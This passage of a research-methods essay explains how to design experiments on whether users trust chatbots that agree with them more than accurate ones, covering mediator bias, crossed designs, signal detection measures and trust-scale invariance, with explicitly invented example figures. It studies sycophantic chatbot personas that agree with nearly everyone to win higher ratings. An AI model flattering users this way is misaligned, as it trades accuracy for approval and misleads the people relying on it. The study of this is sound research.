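Switching personas would raise the company's average rating by 0.34 points. A researcher who adjusted for agreement would report 0.10 and miss about 70% of the effect. Bulbulia describes the same mistake in an experiment on whether people find a claim more credible when a religious authority makes it. If seeing that authority makes participants more religious, adjusting for how religious they are afterwards removes part of the effect.

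The smaller figure instead estimates how much the persona would matter if both versions agreed equally often. That estimate may also be wrong, because the objective persona agrees mainly with people who have made a good case, while the sycophantic one agrees with nearly everyone. The second row therefore compares a well-informed group with a more mixed one. If well-informed people give all chatbots lower ratings, the sycophantic persona's tone will seem to increase trust more than it does.

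Adjusting for agreement, which is a mediator, causes a larger error when the persona strongly affects agreement. *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* reports that, with one mediator and no unmeasured confounders, the bias varied more with the cause's effect on the mediator than with the mediator's effect on the outcome. Adjusting for agreement is therefore particularly unwise in an experiment with an extremely sycophantic chatbot.

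Adjusting for something closely related to agreement can cause a similar problem, as *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* explains for proxies in general. For example, if people talk longer with a chatbot that agrees with them, a researcher who adjusts for conversation length is partly adjusting for agreement.

Statistical adjustment cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of accuracy if every agreeable chatbot in a study is also inaccurate, because the study has no ratings of a chatbot that is both agreeable and accurate. Researchers need to build such a chatbot for the study.

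### Crossing agreement with accuracy

A crossed design includes every combination of two factors, here whether the chatbot agrees with the user and whether it is correct. These combinations are awkward to produce on a yes-or-no question, because a chatbot that agrees with the user is correct only if she is. The combinations therefore also differ in how much the user knows, and probably in how confident she feels.

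Pescetelli and Yeung partly separated the two effects in their dot-counting experiment by setting how often each advisor would agree with right answers and with wrong ones. They first adjusted the difficulty for each person, making the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after a mistake. This kept everyone right about 70% of the time, so the researchers knew roughly how many right and wrong answers to expect.

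| Advisor | Agrees when the participant is right (of 7) | Agrees when the participant is wrong (of 3) | Total agreement | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agreeing | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, disagreeing | 5.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agreeing | 5.5 | 2.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, disagreeing | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

An advisor is correct when it agrees with a right answer or disagrees with a wrong one. Out of 10 answers, the accurate but disagreeing advisor agrees with 5.5 right ones and disagrees with 2.5 wrong ones, so it is correct on 8. The counts include halves because they are averages over many questions.

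This method can only partly separate agreement from accuracy, because an advisor's agreement rate and accuracy can't differ by more than the participant's error rate, which was 30% here. If participants were right 95% of the time, the largest possible difference would be 5 percentage points. The advisors also need access to the participant's answer, so their advice is not independent of it.

A chatbot study can separate the two effects by varying agreement on an opinion and accuracy on separate facts. For example, each participant could discuss a tax with a chatbot that supports or opposes it. The chatbot also gives ten checkable figures, such as the current top rate of the tax or the number of people who pay it. All ten are right in the accurate version, and five are wrong in the inaccurate version. The researchers assign both the stance and the accuracy at random. The wrong figures should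 favour neither side, or the errors would also make one stance more persuasive.

The tone also has to stay the same. Naveed and Fain couldn't separate agreement from tone, and they tested accuracy in different tasks. They recommend studying all three in the same interaction. Researchers could use nearly identical wording in every version, then ask other people to rate how warm each version sounds. Half of these raters should support the tax and half oppose it, because people tend to find a chatbot warmer when it shares their opinion.

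The experiment might produce these invented trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Correct figures | Some incorrect figures | Effect of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Disagrees with the user | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Effect of agreement | 0.4 | 1.0 | |

Accuracy raises trust by 0.9 points on average, and agreement raises it by 0.7. The most worrying result is that the two interact. Errors lower trust in a disagreeing chatbot by 1.2 points but in an agreeing one by only 0.6, so users seem to forgive errors more readily when the chatbot agrees with them. Agreement therefore raises the ratings and also makes them less sensitive to accuracy.

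The rating scale can also produce an interaction. A participant who gives an agreeing chatbot 5 out of 5 can't rate it higher for being accurate. This is less of a concern when the highest average is 4.0 than when it is 4.7, but researchers should check how many people chose the top rating.

Estimating an interaction also takes a large sample. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and each of the four groups has 100 people, the margin of error is about 0.2 points for the average effect of agreement or accuracy, and about 0.4 points for the 0.6-point interaction. Halving the interaction's margin to about 0.2 points would take four times as many participants.

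### Adding feedback, an unrelated task and something to lose

People can respond to errors only if they notice them, so researchers can tell a random half of the participants, after each figure the chatbot gives, whether it was right. If agreement raises trust by 0.7 points without this feedback and by 0.1 with it, most participants probably use agreement as a clue to accuracy only when they have nothing better. If the effect is still 0.7 with feedback, a lack of information about the figures can't explain it.

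That conclusion depends on giving enough feedback, because after two or three figures a reasonable person may still use agreement as a clue. Pescetelli and Yeung compared participants with a simple computer model that rated advisors from feedback alone. The model's trust ratings for equally accurate advisors were about the same, however often the advisors agreed with the participant. People who received the same kind of feedback still trusted the agreeing advisors more.

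Feedback should also cover different kinds of question. Walker and colleagues argue that drivers' experience with automated cars depends on the range of situations they have faced, not on how long or how far they have driven. Similarly, someone who has seen a chatbot get 20 tax rates right has learned little about whether it can explain a medical test.

Researchers should also record how sure people are of their own answers. Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on tasks they felt confident about. Two chatbots that agree with people equally often overall could therefore be trusted differently if one agreed mostly on questions where people were guessing.

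Participants who call a chatbot reliable at an unrelated task, such as converting a recipe from cups to grams, can't just mean that it has the right values on tax. They might still assume that a company with sensible politics builds careful software, so they also need to see how often the chatbot gets conversions right. The shape-sorting experiment by Marks and colleagues combined an unrelated task with information about accuracy.

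Finally, the study could measure reliance by having participants answer new questions for a bonus and decide whether to switch to the chatbot's answer. This helps rule out that they only rated it generously. People may also report more trust than they feel, for instance to seem open-minded about a chatbot that disagreed with them. Bulbulia points out that random assignment doesn't remove this kind of error, because the assigned version of the chatbot causes it.

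Trust ratings and reliance on advice can show different effects. Without feedback, Pescetelli and Yeung's participants didn't report reliably more trust in accurate advisors than in inaccurate ones. But the accurate advisors influenced their decisions somewhat more, though the evidence for this was borderline. From the ratings alone, the researchers might have concluded that accuracy made no difference to participants.

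### Willingness to follow advice and the ability to judge it

A chatbot that shares a user's politics may make her more willing to follow all of its advice, or worse at spotting its mistakes. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell two kinds of things apart, can separate these effects.

Researchers look at the questions on which the chatbot's answer differs from the user's first answer. The hit rate, *H*, is how often she switches when the chatbot is right. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often she switches when it is wrong. Two formulas combine them:

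discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A user with a *d′* of 0 follows right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher value means she is better at telling them apart. She tends to accept advice if *c* is negative and to reject it if *c* is positive.

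The table gives invented results for a chatbot that opposes a user's politics and two possible results for one that shares them.

| Chatbot | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes her politics | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Shares them, first possibility | 80% | 53% | 0.77 | −0.46 |
| Shares them, second possibility | 65% | 55% | 0.26 | −0.26 |

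In the first case, shared politics makes her more willing to accept advice but hardly changes her ability to judge it. In the second, she also becomes much worse at telling good advice from bad. If half of the advice is right, she follows 66.5% of all the advice in the first case and 60% in the second. Someone who counted only how often she followed the chatbot would think the first case was worse.

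*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to more than 41,000 human decisions in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with someone, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a *c* of about 0.63 and a *d′* of about 0.43, which means people were reluctant to change their minds and only slightly better than chance at choosing when to do so.

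Being more willing to accept advice can improve accuracy. In one of the datasets, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting more of its advice, whatever their reason. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore defines over-reliance as using a criterion for accepting advice that is too lenient for what is at stake, and reflexive suspicion as using one that is too strict.

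Explanations, like agreement, can raise willingness without improving judgement. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more, whether or not it was right. But Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in either measure across 16 versions of advice with explanations, so the effect may depend on the task and the kind of explanation.

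The method needs a fair number of questions per participant. Someone who follows all five pieces of right advice has a hit rate of 100%, which makes *z* infinite. Researchers usually add half a hit to the count and one to the total, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. But with so few questions, one different decision can still change *d′* a lot.

### Does the scale work alike for both sides?

Researchers who compare trust scores assume that people with the same level of trust would give the same ratings, whichever group they belong to. They can test this assumption, called measurement invariance, in three steps:

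- Configural invariance: the same items form the same factors in each group.
- Metric invariance: each item is also equally strongly related to its factor in each group.
- Scalar invariance: people with the same level of trust also give the same average rating on each item, whichever group they are in.

Comparing groups' average scores requires the third step. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports that a reliance questionnaire passed all three steps for men and women, for science and other students, and for students whose parents had or hadn't been to university. However, the factors fitted the answers only moderately well, which can happen even when a scale works equally well in each group.

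Scales for trust in AI don't always work the same way in different groups. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a 22-item scale with samples from China and the United States. The scale worked the same way for men and women. Between the two countries, it passed the first two steps of the test for this but only part of the third, because people with the same level of trust rated some items differently depending on their country. In a simple comparison of average scores, a difference between the countries could therefore come from how people answer rather than how much they trust AI.

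How much this matters in practice is less clear. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed a survey of trust in scientists from 68 countries and regions, whose scale failed the third step. Their correction worked for only two of the scale's four factors, so they dropped the other two. Dropping those factors alone changed the ranks of 62 of the 68 countries and regions, and correcting the remaining scores then changed 36, typically by one place. The two changes together also altered 62 ranks, typically by three places. Yang and Ma also note that researchers disagree about whether comparisons between countries require full invariance at all.

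In a study of agreement, an item that works differently for people who agree with the chatbot and people who don't is a greater risk than one that works differently for supporters and opponents of the tax. If opponents rate every chatbot 0.3 points lower for integrity, that difference cancels out of the interaction, as the supporters' general trust did in the earlier example.

Suppose two users both expect a chatbot to get 90% of facts right. The one who shares its politics rates it 4 out of 5 for "reliable" and 5 for "has integrity", while the other rates it 4 for "reliable" and 3 for "has integrity". Their average scores are 4.5 and 3.5, although they expect the same accuracy. Random assignment can't remove this gap, because the chatbot's stance causes it. Researchers should therefore test for invariance between people who agreed with the chatbot and people who disagreed, as well as between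 men and women or between countries. They should also report the effect of agreement on each item, so readers can see whether it changed how accurate people expected the chatbot to be or only what they thought of its principles.
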